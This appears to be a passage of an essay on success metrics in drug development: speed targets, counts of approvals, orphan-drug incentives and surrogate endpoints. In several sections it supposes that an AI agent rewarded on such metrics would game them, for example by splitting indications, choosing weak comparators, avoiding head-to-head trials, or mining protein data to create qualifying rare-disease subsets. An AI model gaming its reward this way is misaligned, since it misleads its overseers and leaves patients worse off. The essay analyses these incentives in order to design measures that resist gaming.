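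Agreeing in advance to measure from the first spending on a programme to the first dose in a patient would prevent most of this, provided that the company also reports every programme it started, including those that never reached a patient. Even then, a speed target favours diseases for which trials produce results quickly. Zasocitinib's psoriasis trials measured skin clearance at 16 weeks, while rentosertib's phase 3 patients need a year of treatment, so an agent rewarded for speed would have good reason to propose drugs for skin conditions.

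### What a saved year is worth

Bristol Myers Squibb aims to use AI to cut its drug development cycle times by 30%. Its chief executive, Chris Boerner, said at the launch of an Anthropic product for pharmaceutical research that the company was "well on our way" to surpassing this target, according to MedCity News. The article doesn't give the start or end of the cycle. A 30% cut would be remarkable for the whole path to approval but modest, by the standards of the table above, for the time needed to choose a molecule.

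Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, explained at the same event why the whole path is hard to shorten. He divided the delays into finding information, organising the work, and waiting for experiments in cells, animals and people. He expects AI to shrink the first two but thinks "the biological latency we're stuck with", and puts this at about 60% of the timeline. He also estimated that AI could cut the path to approval from about 12 years to seven or eight.

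These two estimates are barely compatible. Biological waiting at 60% of a 12-year path takes 7.2 years, so a seven-year path would require shortening some of that waiting too. An eight-year path would require cutting the other 4.8 years to 0.8. If Bristol Myers Squibb's 30% refers to the whole path, the reduction would be 3.6 years, or three-quarters of the delay that isn't biological.

Speed does have value, because patients get a good drug sooner. Suppose a successful drug produces 1,000 QALYs a year from its approval until a better one replaces it ten years later. If the drug is approved a year earlier and the replacement arrives on the same date, patients gain another 1,000 QALYs. But a drug entering phase 1 has only a 6.7% chance of approval, so the expected gain from the saved year is 67 QALYs. Raising that chance by one percentage point would add 1% of the drug's ten-year total of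 10,000 QALYs, or 100. In general, if a drug has a chance $p$ of success and would be useful for $T$ years, saving one year adds the same expected benefit as raising $p$ by $p/T$, which here is about 0.7 percentage points.

Narasimhan also suggested that AI might double the industry's success rate, from about 8% to 16%. On the same assumptions, this would be worth more than twice as much as the four or five years he hopes to save. But he cautioned that AI has not solved the problem of choosing the right target, and much of the improvement would have to come from choosing better ones.

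Faster discovery may not save patients any time if candidates have to wait for a trial. A company that can afford three phase 2 trials a year will still run three if its agents supply 20 candidates instead of ten. The extra candidates help only if the company can tell which ones are better, which depends on the predictive validity of its tests. If an agent saves six months of chemistry, the company could use some of that time to check whether the drug's target matters in the disease, but a speed metric would count this as a delay.

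## Counting approvals

A drug that passes phase 3 still needs a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it. Approval is the first milestone that someone outside the company decides. The company chooses its own assays, names its own candidates and decides when to start timing a programme, so approvals are harder to inflate than any earlier measure. But a count of approvals doesn't show how much better off patients are.

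### What an approval certifies

The FDA regulates the safety and effectiveness of drugs (Congressional Research Service, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*). In practice, "effective" usually means that patients on the drug did better than patients on placebo, by a measure the agency accepts. The company doesn't normally have to show that its drug is better than the best existing treatment, or even as good. Naci (2015) points out that regulators don't require this comparison even for a follow-on drug (one that works the same way as drugs already on sale) in a class with several effective drugs.

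Requiring a new drug to be better than an older one would keep some useful medicines off the market. Some patients can't tolerate the older drug or don't respond to it, so a second one can help them even if it is no better on average. Trials against an older drug also tend to need more patients, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference the trial has to detect. If a new drug helps 20 percentage points more patients than placebo does, but only five points more than the older drug, a trial against the older drug needs about 16 times as many people as one against placebo.

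Approval is still a real test. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the agency approved 46 novel drugs in 2025 and sent 19 rejection letters about 18 others. But counting approvals gives a drug for 300 people the same weight as a drug for three million, and a slight improvement the same weight as a cure.

### How many drugs, and at what cost

The FDA approved an average of about 47 novel drugs a year from 2016 to 2025, ranging from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018. The 2026 total will exceed that average, since Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), a tracker matched to the agency's own list, had reached 57 by 24 November.

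These totals depend heavily on what counts as an approval. The FDA's main drug centre approved the 46 novel drugs of 2025, and another centre handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies. *US FDA caps 2025 with December high of 27 drug approvals* (Lanier, 2026) reports a total of 226, based on a much broader count by the trade publication BioWorld.

| What counts as an approval | Number in 2025 |
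|---|---|
| Novel drugs that work in a new way | 20 |
| All novel drugs from the main drug centre | 46 |
| Novel products from both centres | 58 |
| Main centre's novel drugs plus new forms and formulations of old ones | 123 |
| BioWorld's count | 226 |

The label "novel" can overstate how new a drug is. One of the 46 was Keytruda Qlex, which combines pembrolizumab, a cancer drug on sale since 2014, with a new enzyme that lets nurses inject it under the skin. The FDA acknowledges that some drugs it classifies as new for administrative purposes are closely related to ones it approved earlier.

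The trend in approvals looks much worse when they are divided by research spending. The OECD reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Scannell and his co-workers named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards because computer chips had improved so quickly over the same period under Moore's law. Annual approvals stayed at 20 to 30 until about 2010 and have since roughly doubled, but for most of that time spending grew much faster.

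One explanation for the decline in approvals per dollar is the industry's own success. When a good drug loses its patent, cheap copies appear, and any later drug for the same disease has to compete with them. Companies therefore move to diseases that have proved hard to treat, where more of their candidates fail. The decline stopped around 2010, but newer drugs each have fewer eligible patients, partly because more of them treat rare diseases.

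AI agents might reverse Eroom's law, the long decline in drug approvals per dollar of R&D, but that ratio would also rise if they simply made follow-on drugs cheaper to develop. Halving the cost of each one would double approvals per dollar for those drugs, even if no patient was better off than on the older treatment. The long-run comparison is also loose because, as the OECD notes, an approval today doesn't mean the same as one in the 1960s.

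### How many approvals bring added benefit

Germany has assessed the added benefit of nearly every new drug since 2011. *The impact of additive or substitutive clinical study design* explains that the manufacturer must show a gain in survival, symptoms, side effects or quality of life over an appropriate existing therapy, and that a surrogate endpoint counts only if researchers have validated it. The result informs price negotiations.

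Wieseler and colleagues (2019), in *New drugs*, analysed the first 216 assessments by IQWiG, the institute where they work. The assessments covered drugs that entered the German market between 2011 and 2017, 64 of which were existing medicines with a new use. The added benefit was major for 21 drugs, considerable for 33 and minor for 19. Another 16 had an added benefit that the assessors couldn't quantify. According to Scientific American, 58% of the drugs had no proven added benefit.

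Later studies in other countries found much the same. *Provenance and Clinical Benefit of Medicines Introduced to the French Market* examined 632 medicines introduced between 2008 and 2018 and found that more than two-thirds offered no clinical benefit over existing options. BMJ Group's *Patients need better treatments, not just more of the same, says expert* reports that fewer than half of drugs' first approved uses in the United States and Europe between 2011 and 2020 added substantial value. These studies use different standards for benefit and cover many of the same drugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but none supports the assumption that a typical approval improves on existing care.

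A drug without a proven added benefit may still be better than the older treatment. IQWiG's *Early benefit assessment reveals weaknesses in the development of new drugs* (2019) reports that often there was no study against standard treatment, or the study compared the new drug with an unsuitable treatment, such as a drug not licensed for those patients. Only in a smaller number of cases did a proper comparison find no clear difference. If half of the unproven drugs are better than the older treatment, the share with added benefit rises from 41% to about 70%.

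Some verdicts improve with time. *Critical analysis of the prescription and evaluation of protein kinase inhibitors* followed 20 cancer drugs in Germany. The share of verdicts of no added benefit fell from 52% at first assessment to 46% in 2020, and from 57% to 14% in one group of four drugs. But IQWiG says that, across all drugs, companies rarely run and publish studies after approval, and that those studies rarely confirm an added benefit.

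The 58% is therefore best read as a measure of the evidence. It probably overstates the share of new drugs that are no better than old ones, but nobody knows by how much. That uncertainty matters less when deciding what to reward, because the company chose which trials to run. Under a count of approvals, it gets the same credit whether or not it makes the comparison that doctors need.

### Regulators have targets too

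Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. In 2025 it met its target date for 44 of the 46 novel drugs. Meeting deadlines is a success metric for the regulator, and it measures how fast reviews are more easily than how careful they are.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, measured by withdrawals from the market and new "black box" warnings, the most prominent kind on an American label. The FDA found errors in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected rates of 15% for 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the agency's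 records had errors too.

The FDA published its own count of the same number of drugs.

| | Near deadline (88 drugs) | Other approvals (226 drugs) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety | 5.7% | 2.7% | 0.19 |
| New boxed warning | 11.4% | 8.4% | 0.395 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but with only 11 withdrawals the test is weak. The data are compatible with withdrawals being anywhere from a third less common among near-deadline drugs to almost seven times as common. The FDA also tested the two kinds of problem separately, whereas Carpenter combined them. If each drug is counted once, the FDA's lists show a problem for 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs (15%) and 23 of the 226 others (10%). Carpenter's corrected rate for the near-deadline group is also 15%, so the FDA and Carpenter disagree mainly about the other drugs.

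Later work hasn't settled the matter. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions pile up before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, an FDA economist, replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link disappears with cleaner data and controls for other differences between drugs. *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017) summarises a study by agency officials, which also found that closeness to the deadline didn't predict withdrawals or boxed warnings among more than 200 drugs.

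In the same year, however, Downing, Shah and their co-workers found 1.9 times the usual rate of safety events after near-deadline approvals. Their abstract, which katheride reproduces in *Hot Topics*, covers 222 drugs and gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. They also counted the FDA's less serious safety announcements, which brought the total to 123 events and gave them a better chance of detecting a difference.

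Drugs approved near a deadline could have more safety problems even if the deadline isn't the cause. Difficult applications take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline, and difficult drugs may also be riskier. Downing's team found fewer safety events after reviews of under 200 days, which fits this explanation. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by looking at informal deadlines, such as the days before major national holidays, which have little to do with how hard a drug is to judge. Drugs approved near those dates had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening incidents and death. Cohen's team attributes this to regulators clearing pending applications to meet internal targets.

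Speed alone doesn't seem to make drugs less safe. Chandra and Kao found that the FDA's breakthrough programme, which gives companies closer guidance on promising drugs, cut clinical development time by 23% without affecting later safety. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings after the 1992 law, although Nardinelli co-wrote that study too. It seems fairly clear that targets change when regulators decide, and plausible but unproven that they also make approved drugs less safe.

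The question is becoming more pressing because a new FDA voucher programme aims to cut some reviews from 10–12 months to one or two.

### What an agent paid per approval would do

An agent that earned a reward for each approval could raise its total considerably without breaking any rule.

- It would follow known targets. If another company's drug has already shown that acting on a protein helps patients, much of the risk in phase 2 is gone. Suppose such a programme has a 20% chance of approval and one with a new target has 5%. The agent would get four times as many approvals from the same number of programmes by never trying anything new.
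- It would split indications, the uses for which a regulator approves a drug. In 2025 the FDA approved Jascayd for one scarring disease of the lungs and later for a related one. Both groups of patients needed treatment, but a count of indications scores this as two successes, and an agent could divide diseases much more finely. BMJ Group reports that only about a third of later indications add substantial value. Narrow indications can also qualify a drug for orphan incentives.
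- It would choose weak comparators, such as a placebo, an outdated drug or no control group at all. *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation* looked at 123 German assessments of medicines backed by single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the new drug. In 64% of them the verdict was no proof of added benefit, and in another 30% the benefit couldn't be quantified.
- It would shop among regulators, applying first wherever the requirements were lightest or the review fastest, and it might count one molecule's approvals in ten countries as ten. It would also look for routes with easier endpoints, such as accelerated approval. The FDA was the first regulator to approve 70% of its novel drugs in 2025, but this isn't evidence of shopping, since the United States is also the most profitable market.

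A contract can block some of these moves by naming the regulator and the comparator in advance and counting each active ingredient once. But it can't easily stop the agent from choosing small, safe improvements, and that choice can harm patients the most.

Consider two programmes with the same budget. The first wins six approvals, each for a drug that 20,000 patients take and that improves their lives by 0.02 QALYs a year over the best existing treatment. The second wins two approvals, each for 50,000 patients who gain 0.15 QALYs a year. Their annual totals are

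$$6 \times 20{,}000 \times 0.02 = 2{,}400 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.15 = 15{,}000.$$

The first programme has three times as many approvals as the second but produces less than a sixth of the health. It would need 38 approvals of the same kind to produce more health than the second. The second programme is probably riskier, but that rarely changes which is better. Suppose it wins either both approvals or neither. Even if the first programme were certain to succeed, the second would produce more health on average if its chance of success were above 16%. An agent rewarded per approval would prefer the first programme unless the second was more than three times as likely to succeed.

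### What follow-on drugs are worth

Rewarding only new targets would be the wrong way to correct for this. Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill whose claim to be AI-discovered is disputed, acts on the same protein as an already approved drug, deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, describes a double-blind trial in which Takeda compared the two drugs directly in 606 adults.

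| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Deucravacitinib |
|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis completely clear | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Severity score at least 90% lower | 62.5% | 34.0% |

For every four or five patients who took zasocitinib instead of the older pill, one more had completely clear skin. That is a large gain for a drug whose target isn't new. The trial has limits: it lasted 16 weeks, Takeda ran it, and it didn't include the injected antibodies that many people with psoriasis use. But it shows whether patients should take the new drug or the old one, which most approvals don't.

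Takeda's incentive for this trial probably came from the market. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reports that the result could give Takeda a commercial advantage over Bristol's drug. Takeda's pivotal trials had compared zasocitinib with placebo and with apremilast, another older pill. An agent rewarded only for approval would have had no reason to propose the head-to-head trial and some reason to avoid it, since zasocitinib might have lost.

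A follow-on drug can also be useful without being any better than the original, because a health system with two similar drugs to choose from can refuse to buy the more expensive one. Suppose 50,000 patients take a drug that costs $20,000 a year, and a rival brings the price down by 20%, saving the health system $200 million a year. If the system can buy a QALY elsewhere for $50,000, that money is worth 4,000 QALYs, more than all six drugs in the first programme above produced. This works only if the buyer is free to switch and spends the savings on health. The benefit is greatest for the second drug in a class, since a sixth adds little bargaining power.

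Counts of novel drugs leave out the products that do most to lower prices. In 2025 the FDA approved 18 biosimilars, which are competitors' close copies of existing biological drugs, but the year's count of 46 novel drugs includes none of them. The count also leaves out Augmentin XR, an old antibiotic that the agency approved that year for return to the market to ease shortages.

Follow-on drugs can also raise costs. Generic copies often settle at around 10% of the original price, according to the OECD. If a company launches a slightly better version of its own drug shortly before the patent expires and persuades doctors to switch, the health system may keep paying full price for years when a generic would provide nearly the same benefit for about a tenth as much.

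## Rare-disease incentives and the redefinition of diseases

Dividing one disease into several can raise a company's approval count, and in the United States it can also make each part small enough to qualify for orphan designation under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. The Act now defines a rare disease mainly as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. Congress wanted to help patients whom drug companies neglected, and it used the number of patients as a proxy for neglect. The proxy has done a lot of good, but companies have found two main ways to satisfy it with diseases that are not neglected.

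### What the Act offers, and what it achieved

To get orphan designation from the FDA, a company must show that the disease is rare and that the drug might plausibly treat it. *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023) lists the benefits of designation. The company gets a tax credit of 25% (formerly 50%) on qualifying research costs and pays no fee for the FDA's review. If the FDA approves the drug, it normally can't approve a competitor's version of the same drug for the same use for seven years, though different drugs for the disease can still compete.

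*What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?* (Herder, 2017) recounts that under the original 1983 law, a disease qualified only if it was so rare that a company couldn't reasonably expect American sales to cover the cost of a drug. A year later, Congress added a threshold of 200,000 patients and kept the cost test as an alternative for more common diseases. Counting patients is much easier than examining a company's finances, and nearly all of the more than 2,000 designations granted by 2011 relied on the count. But a disease can meet the patient threshold and still fail the cost test. At $100,000 per patient per year, which Herder describes as a routine price for an orphan drug, 10,000 patients bring in $1 billion a year.

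Before the Act, the FDA approved about two drugs a year for rare diseases. Fermaglich and Miller, who work in the FDA's orphan office, count 882 designations that had led to an approval by the end of 2022, or about 22 a year, for 392 diseases. The approved drugs include some that have considerably lengthened the lives of people with cystic fibrosis. Advances in genetics explain part of the increase, and nobody knows how many of these drugs would have been developed without the Act. But the increase is tenfold, so the Act probably contributed to it. Even now, only about 5% of the estimated 7,000 to 10,000 rare diseases have an approved drug.

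The effort is spread unevenly, with 185 designations for pancreatic cancer and only one each for 442 other diseases. The rarity threshold is based on the number of living patients, so a treatment that keeps people alive makes their disease less rare. HIV has had more initial orphan approvals than any other disease, and the FDA no longer considers it rare.

### Slicing a common disease

Suppose 900,000 Americans have a disease. It is too common to qualify as rare, but a company could use a blood test to divide the patients into six groups of 150,000, each small enough to qualify.

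| | One disease | Six subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900,000 | 6 × 150,000 = 900,000 |
| Diseases below the threshold | 0 | 6 |
| Possible seven-year exclusivity periods | 0 | 6 |
| Health gained from a drug that works equally well in everyone | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Critics call dividing a common disease into subsets small enough to qualify for orphan-drug incentives "salami slicing". Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017), in *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, measured how often orphan drugs were for patients identified by a genetic variant or another test result. Of the 229 new drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2015, 84 had orphan designation, and 13 of those were for such patients. Eleven of the 13 treated cancer, and they made up 28% of the new orphan cancer drugs. The other two treated cystic fibrosis, which is already rare, so they would have qualified without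 being limited to a subset of patients. Salami slicing therefore accounts for at most 11 of the 84 orphan drugs, or 13%.

These drugs were not especially hard to develop. The median time from the first human trials to the application for approval was 4.6 years, compared with 6.9 years of clinical trials for non-orphan cancer drugs in a similar period. A median of 225 patients received the drug in pivotal trials. The cancer drugs had a median price of $9,897 a month, compared with $8,701 for non-orphan cancer drugs. All eight that had been on sale long enough to appear in treatment guidelines had at least one recommended off-label use, although Kesselheim and colleagues didn't measure how often doctors prescribed them that way.

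### The orphan-subset rule

Slicing works only if the FDA accepts the subset. In 1992 the agency began requiring that a subset be "medically plausible", a term it left undefined. Since 2013, according to Herder, a company has also had to show why its drug would be inappropriate for patients outside the subset. In the example, none of the six groups should qualify if the drug calms inflammation in all 900,000 patients, but one group should qualify if the drug blocks a faulty protein that only that group makes.

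Many cancer subsets pass this test because they are biologically real. About 5% of non-small-cell lung cancers have a rearranged gene called *ALK*, and drugs such as crizotinib act on the protein it encodes. If a drug helps only those patients, the average effect in a trial of everyone with the cancer would be a twentieth as large, and the trial would need roughly 400 times as many people to detect it. Testing the drug only in the subset is better science, and it spares the other 95% of patients a treatment that wouldn't help them.

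Kesselheim and colleagues could accept all of this and still object to the subsidy. If a subset is real, cheap to study and profitable, companies will pursue it without help. Under the 2013 rule, the FDA considers whether a subset makes medical sense, but not whether companies would have neglected it without the subsidy. Herder takes the figures from 2009 to 2015 as a sign that the rule may be too weak. The figures are weak evidence for this, because the FDA approved several of the 13 drugs before the rule existed.

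The FDA applies the rule to one disease at a time, which leaves a bigger gap. Treatment guidelines also support the *ALK* drug ceritinib for some soft-tissue tumours with the same mutation. The drug can qualify separately for each disease, however many patients it could treat in total. Kesselheim and colleagues propose counting everyone with the mutation, across all cancers, towards the 200,000-patient limit.

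### Starting with the rare use

A company can also win its first approval for a rare disease and then expand to a common one. Patients with the rare disease have few alternatives, so the company can set a high price, and it may be able to keep much of that price when the drug reaches a larger market. Researchers call a drug used for both rare and common diseases a partial orphan.

*Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity as a conditional public-law entitlement* (Quan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that partial orphans are 13% of approved cancer drugs but 30% of spending by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It also reports that the median time from a first orphan use to a common disease is only 1.3 years. These figures come from *Economics of Cancer Drugs* (Michaeli and Michaeli, 2023), which covers 170 cancer drugs approved since 2000, but two of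 the three differ from the original.

The 13% is correct (22 of 170 drugs). The 30% is $9.1 billion of the $30 billion that Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, together spent on drugs in this sample in 2020. It is not a share of all Medicare spending. The 1.3 years is the median time from a drug's first approval to its second, whatever the second was for, and it includes drugs first approved for a common disease. Only 11 of the 22 were first approved for a rare disease. Their approval dates give a median of 1.25 years to the first approval for a common disease, which is close to the misquoted figure.

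The time between a drug's approval for a rare use and its approval for a common one ranged from seven weeks for avelumab to seven years for ipilimumab. No company can plan and run a cancer trial in seven weeks, so avelumab's trials for the two uses must have overlapped, and the trial for the rare use may just have finished first. A rare use followed quickly by a common one is therefore weak evidence that a company planned to exploit the Orphan Drug Act. Prices fit the critics' claim of exploitation somewhat better. Drugs that started with a rare use cost a median of $14,734 a month, against $12,624 for those that started with a common one, but each group has only 11 drugs.

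Most orphan drugs gain no further uses after their first approval. *Follow-On Indications for Orphan Drugs Related to the Inflation Reduction Act* followed 280 orphan drugs approved from 2003 to 2022 and found that 63 had gained a further use by April 2023. Of the 152 further uses, 92 were also for rare conditions. Spending is concentrated in a few drugs that are used very widely for common diseases. Michaeli and Michaeli cite earlier estimates that rare diseases account for 8% of spending on the arthritis drug adalimumab and 2% of spending on the breast cancer drug trastuzumab.

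There is also an argument for encouraging companies to begin with the rare disease. *Rare Disease Month Developments, Part 2* (Valentine, Koblitz and Tobolowsky, 2026) points out that once a drug is approved for a common disease, generic makers can eventually copy it for that use, and doctors can prescribe the copy for the rare disease too. Exclusivity on a rare use added later is then worth little, so a company that doesn't study the rare disease first may never study it.

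### Two changes to the price-negotiation exemption

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate the prices of some expensive drugs. Morgan Lewis' *Orphan Drugs Big Breaks* (2025) explains that the law exempted a drug approved only for a single rare disease, but that a designation for a second rare disease ended the exemption, even if the FDA had not approved the drug for that disease. The best way to keep a successful orphan drug exempt was therefore to avoid a second designation.

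Companies seem to have responded to the Inflation Reduction Act. The National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group funded by drug companies, reported in May 2025 that first orphan designations had held steady since the law passed, while the share of drugs receiving a second had fallen by 48%. BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress* quotes the Council's warning that the analysis is exploratory. The analysis followed drugs for at most 18 months, and the pandemic may have affected the numbers.

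A company can ask for designation at any time before it applies for approval, so some may only have delayed the paperwork while their research continued. A cancelled trial is stronger evidence that research stopped. In October 2022 Alnylam dropped a planned phase 3 trial of vutrisiran in Stargardt disease, an inherited form of sight loss, and a spokeswoman told BioSpace that the drug's orphan status was the reason. Alnylam had an interest in blaming the law, but it also had a great deal to lose by running the trial. Vutrisiran earned more than $970 million in 2024 from its existing uses.

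In July 2025 Congress widened the exemption to drugs for one or more rare diseases, provided they aren't also for common diseases. Patterson, McKeefer and Finegold, who also work for the Council, found in *Early Patterns in Second Orphan Drug Designations* that 27 orphan drugs gained a second designation in the next six months, 15 of them for rare cancers. They don't give a comparable count for an earlier six months, so the 27 could be a rebound, a continued slump or the normal rate. Companies had probably filed some of the requests before the law changed.

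The fall after 2022 and the Alnylam case suggest that the exemption probably affects what companies do, but the size of the effect is unknown. A better study would count second designations and new trials in second rare diseases each quarter from about 2018. It would compare these counts with those for drugs that treat childhood diseases. Medicare rarely buys these drugs, so the exemption should hardly affect them.

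The wider exemption also has drawbacks. *Medicare Spending on Orphan Drugs With Single and Multiple Rare Disease Indications* puts drugs with several rare uses and no common one at 5.4% of Medicare's $287 billion drug spending in 2022, or about $15 billion. BioCentury's *Pitched as savior for small biotechs, Orphan Cures Act boosts big pharmas* (2025) reports that the change has shielded some blockbusters from negotiation. A company with a lucrative orphan drug can now add rare diseases without losing the exemption, but adding a common disease would end it, so the company has a new reason not to test the drug in one.

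### New rules on exclusivity and fees

Congress has also settled how much of a disease each exclusivity period covers. The FDA had long limited exclusivity to the use it approved, such as treating adults with a given disease, but in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act protected the drug for the whole disease. The case concerned amifampridine, which one company sold for adults with a rare muscle-weakening disorder and another sold for children. Sidley's *The Evolving Global Landscape for Orphan Drug Exclusivity* quotes the FDA's warning that companies would focus on "the smallest, easiest-to-study populations" and gain exclusivity for all other patients with the disease.

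A statute signed on 3 February 2026 restored the FDA's reading and applied it to past approvals. A company can no longer study the easiest tenth of the patients and keep competitors away from the rest. But in *Better Late Than Never?*, the law firm Cooley expects more exclusivity awards within the same disease, because several companies can now each protect a different use. A company with one drug can also collect a separate period for each use it studies. This rewards companies for running real trials in neglected patients, but also for dividing a disease into narrower uses. By contrast, the European Union's near-final reform, published in March 2026, would give each active substance a single exclusivity period, with at most two one-year extensions for further rare uses, according to Sidley.

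The fee waiver may shrink too. A company currently pays nothing extra when it adds a common use to a drug that entered the market as an orphan drug. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals, program enhancements in commitment letter* describes a proposal to charge half the full $4.7 million application fee, or about $2.35 million, for the first such addition. Medicare and Medicaid spent an average of $570 million on each partial orphan cancer drug in 2020, so the charge equals about a day and a half of that spending. It would recover some money but probably wouldn't change companies' plans. Earlier in the year, the FDA also proposed ending a small-company exemption from a yearly fee of about $400,000 once a drug has a common use. Congress has to pass a new fee law before any of this takes effect, and the current one expires on 30 September 2027, as Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026)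 notes.

### What an agent would do with a threshold

A company needs a plausible biomarker to divide a common disease into rare ones, and until recently finding one took years of research. An agent with blood samples from a trial could measure 5,000 proteins in each patient. For each protein, the fifth of patients with the highest levels would represent 180,000 of the 900,000 people with the disease, which is below the rare-disease threshold. So would the fifth with the lowest levels. That gives the agent 10,000 groups small enough to qualify before it combines any proteins, even if none of the proteins has anything to do with the disease.

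The orphan-subset rule would stop most of these, because the agent would have to argue that the drug is unsuitable for everyone else. But the agent could search the same trial for proteins that seem to separate patients who responded from those who didn't. At the 5% level, about 250 of 5,000 irrelevant proteins would seem to do this by chance. If regulators accepted one of them, a drug that works in all 900,000 patients might carry a label for 180,000, and insurers could refuse to pay for the rest. The best protection is a new trial that includes patients outside the proposed subset. Japan may face this problem sooner than other countries. Quan and colleagues report that since January 2025 it has accepted subsets of common diseases if fewer than 50,000 patients could be treated with the drug, though it also requires high medical need.

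No choice of threshold would solve this, and neither would a smooth formula. Let $f(n)$ be the reward for treating a group of $n$ patients. Favouring rare diseases means that the reward per patient, $f(n)/n$, falls as the group grows. For any two groups of size $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$f(a) + f(b) > a\,\frac{f(a+b)}{a+b} + b\,\frac{f(a+b)}{a+b} = f(a+b).$$

If the reward per patient is higher for rarer diseases, splitting a disease into smaller groups always increases the total reward. The only reward that splitting can't change is one proportional to the number of patients, which would give developers little reason to work on a disease with 500 patients. Anyone who wants to favour rare diseases therefore has to let someone other than the recipient of the reward define the groups, or recombine split groups before calculating the reward.

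### Measures that are harder to slice

Several existing proposals do one or the other.

| Measure | Effect on the six subsets | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total patients across all uses of the drug | They add up to 900,000, so the drug doesn't qualify | The developer can make six near-identical molecules |
| All patients with the drug's target, as Kesselheim and colleagues propose | The same, if all six share the target | Someone must decide when two targets are the same |
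| A cap on revenue, for which Michaeli and Michaeli suggest $750 million | Support shrinks or ends once sales pass the cap | It also penalises a very good drug for a truly rare disease |
| Evidence of market neglect, as Herder proposes | The whole market counts, however anyone divides it | The company supplies the cost figures |
| An official list of diseases, as in China | A new subset earns nothing until officials list it | China's 207 listed diseases are about 15% of the rare diseases identified there |

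Total patients across all uses is probably the best starting point for an agent, because an outsider can check it and the agent can't change it by renaming a disease. The total should cover all molecules that act on the same target in the same way, so that near-copies aren't counted separately. A sharp limit would repeat the mistake of 2022. A drug with 190,000 eligible patients would lose its whole reward by adding a disease with 20,000, so nobody would propose the second trial. If the reward fell steadily from its full value at 200,000 patients to nothing at 400,000, adding that disease would reduce it by 5%, and the six subsets together would still earn nothing.

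Whoever sets the metric should also fix the list of diseases before the agent starts, using a standard classification, and let an independent panel decide whether to recognize any subset the agent proposes later. The agent could still discover that a drug works only in certain patients. It would earn credit for the patients who benefit and those spared a useless treatment, with no bonus for dividing patients into more groups.

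## Drugs approved on surrogate endpoints

An agent can earn credit for helping patients only if someone measures whether its drug helped them. Many trials instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood value or a tumour scan, because it changes sooner than patients' health does. Regulators often accept surrogate endpoints. Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit.

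A surrogate can give an agent feedback years earlier. But some drugs that improved a surrogate did not help patients, and a few killed them.

### How a surrogate can fail

Suppose a drug changes a surrogate by $\Delta_S$. Its effect on the outcome that patients care about is roughly

$$\Delta_T = \beta\,\Delta_S + \gamma,$$

where $\beta$ is how much the outcome improves for each unit of improvement in the surrogate, and $\gamma$ is everything the drug does to patients by other routes. If $\beta$ is zero, the drug can move the sign and leave the disease alone, as when aspirin brings down the temperature of someone with pneumonia. If $\gamma$ is large and negative, the drug can do net harm even if the surrogate matters.

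The best-known failure involved heart drugs. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers first gave each patient a drug openly and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so the surrogate had improved in everyone who entered the comparison. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the deaths after an average of ten months.

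| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. They slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, and in damaged muscle this can apparently cause the fatal rhythms doctors hoped to prevent. An AI agent rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have ranked these drugs near the top.

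### What it takes to validate a surrogate

A strong correlation between the surrogate and the outcome among patients doesn't show that a drug that improves the surrogate will also improve the outcome. Suppose 200 people have a cancer, and the half with a slow-growing form live 30 months while the half with an aggressive form live ten, whether or not they take a certain drug. The drug shrinks the tumour in 60 of the slow cases and 20 of the aggressive ones. Patients whose tumours shrank then live 25 months on average, and the rest live about 17. Tumour shrinkage predicts survival well in this group, even though the drug didn't extend anyone's life.

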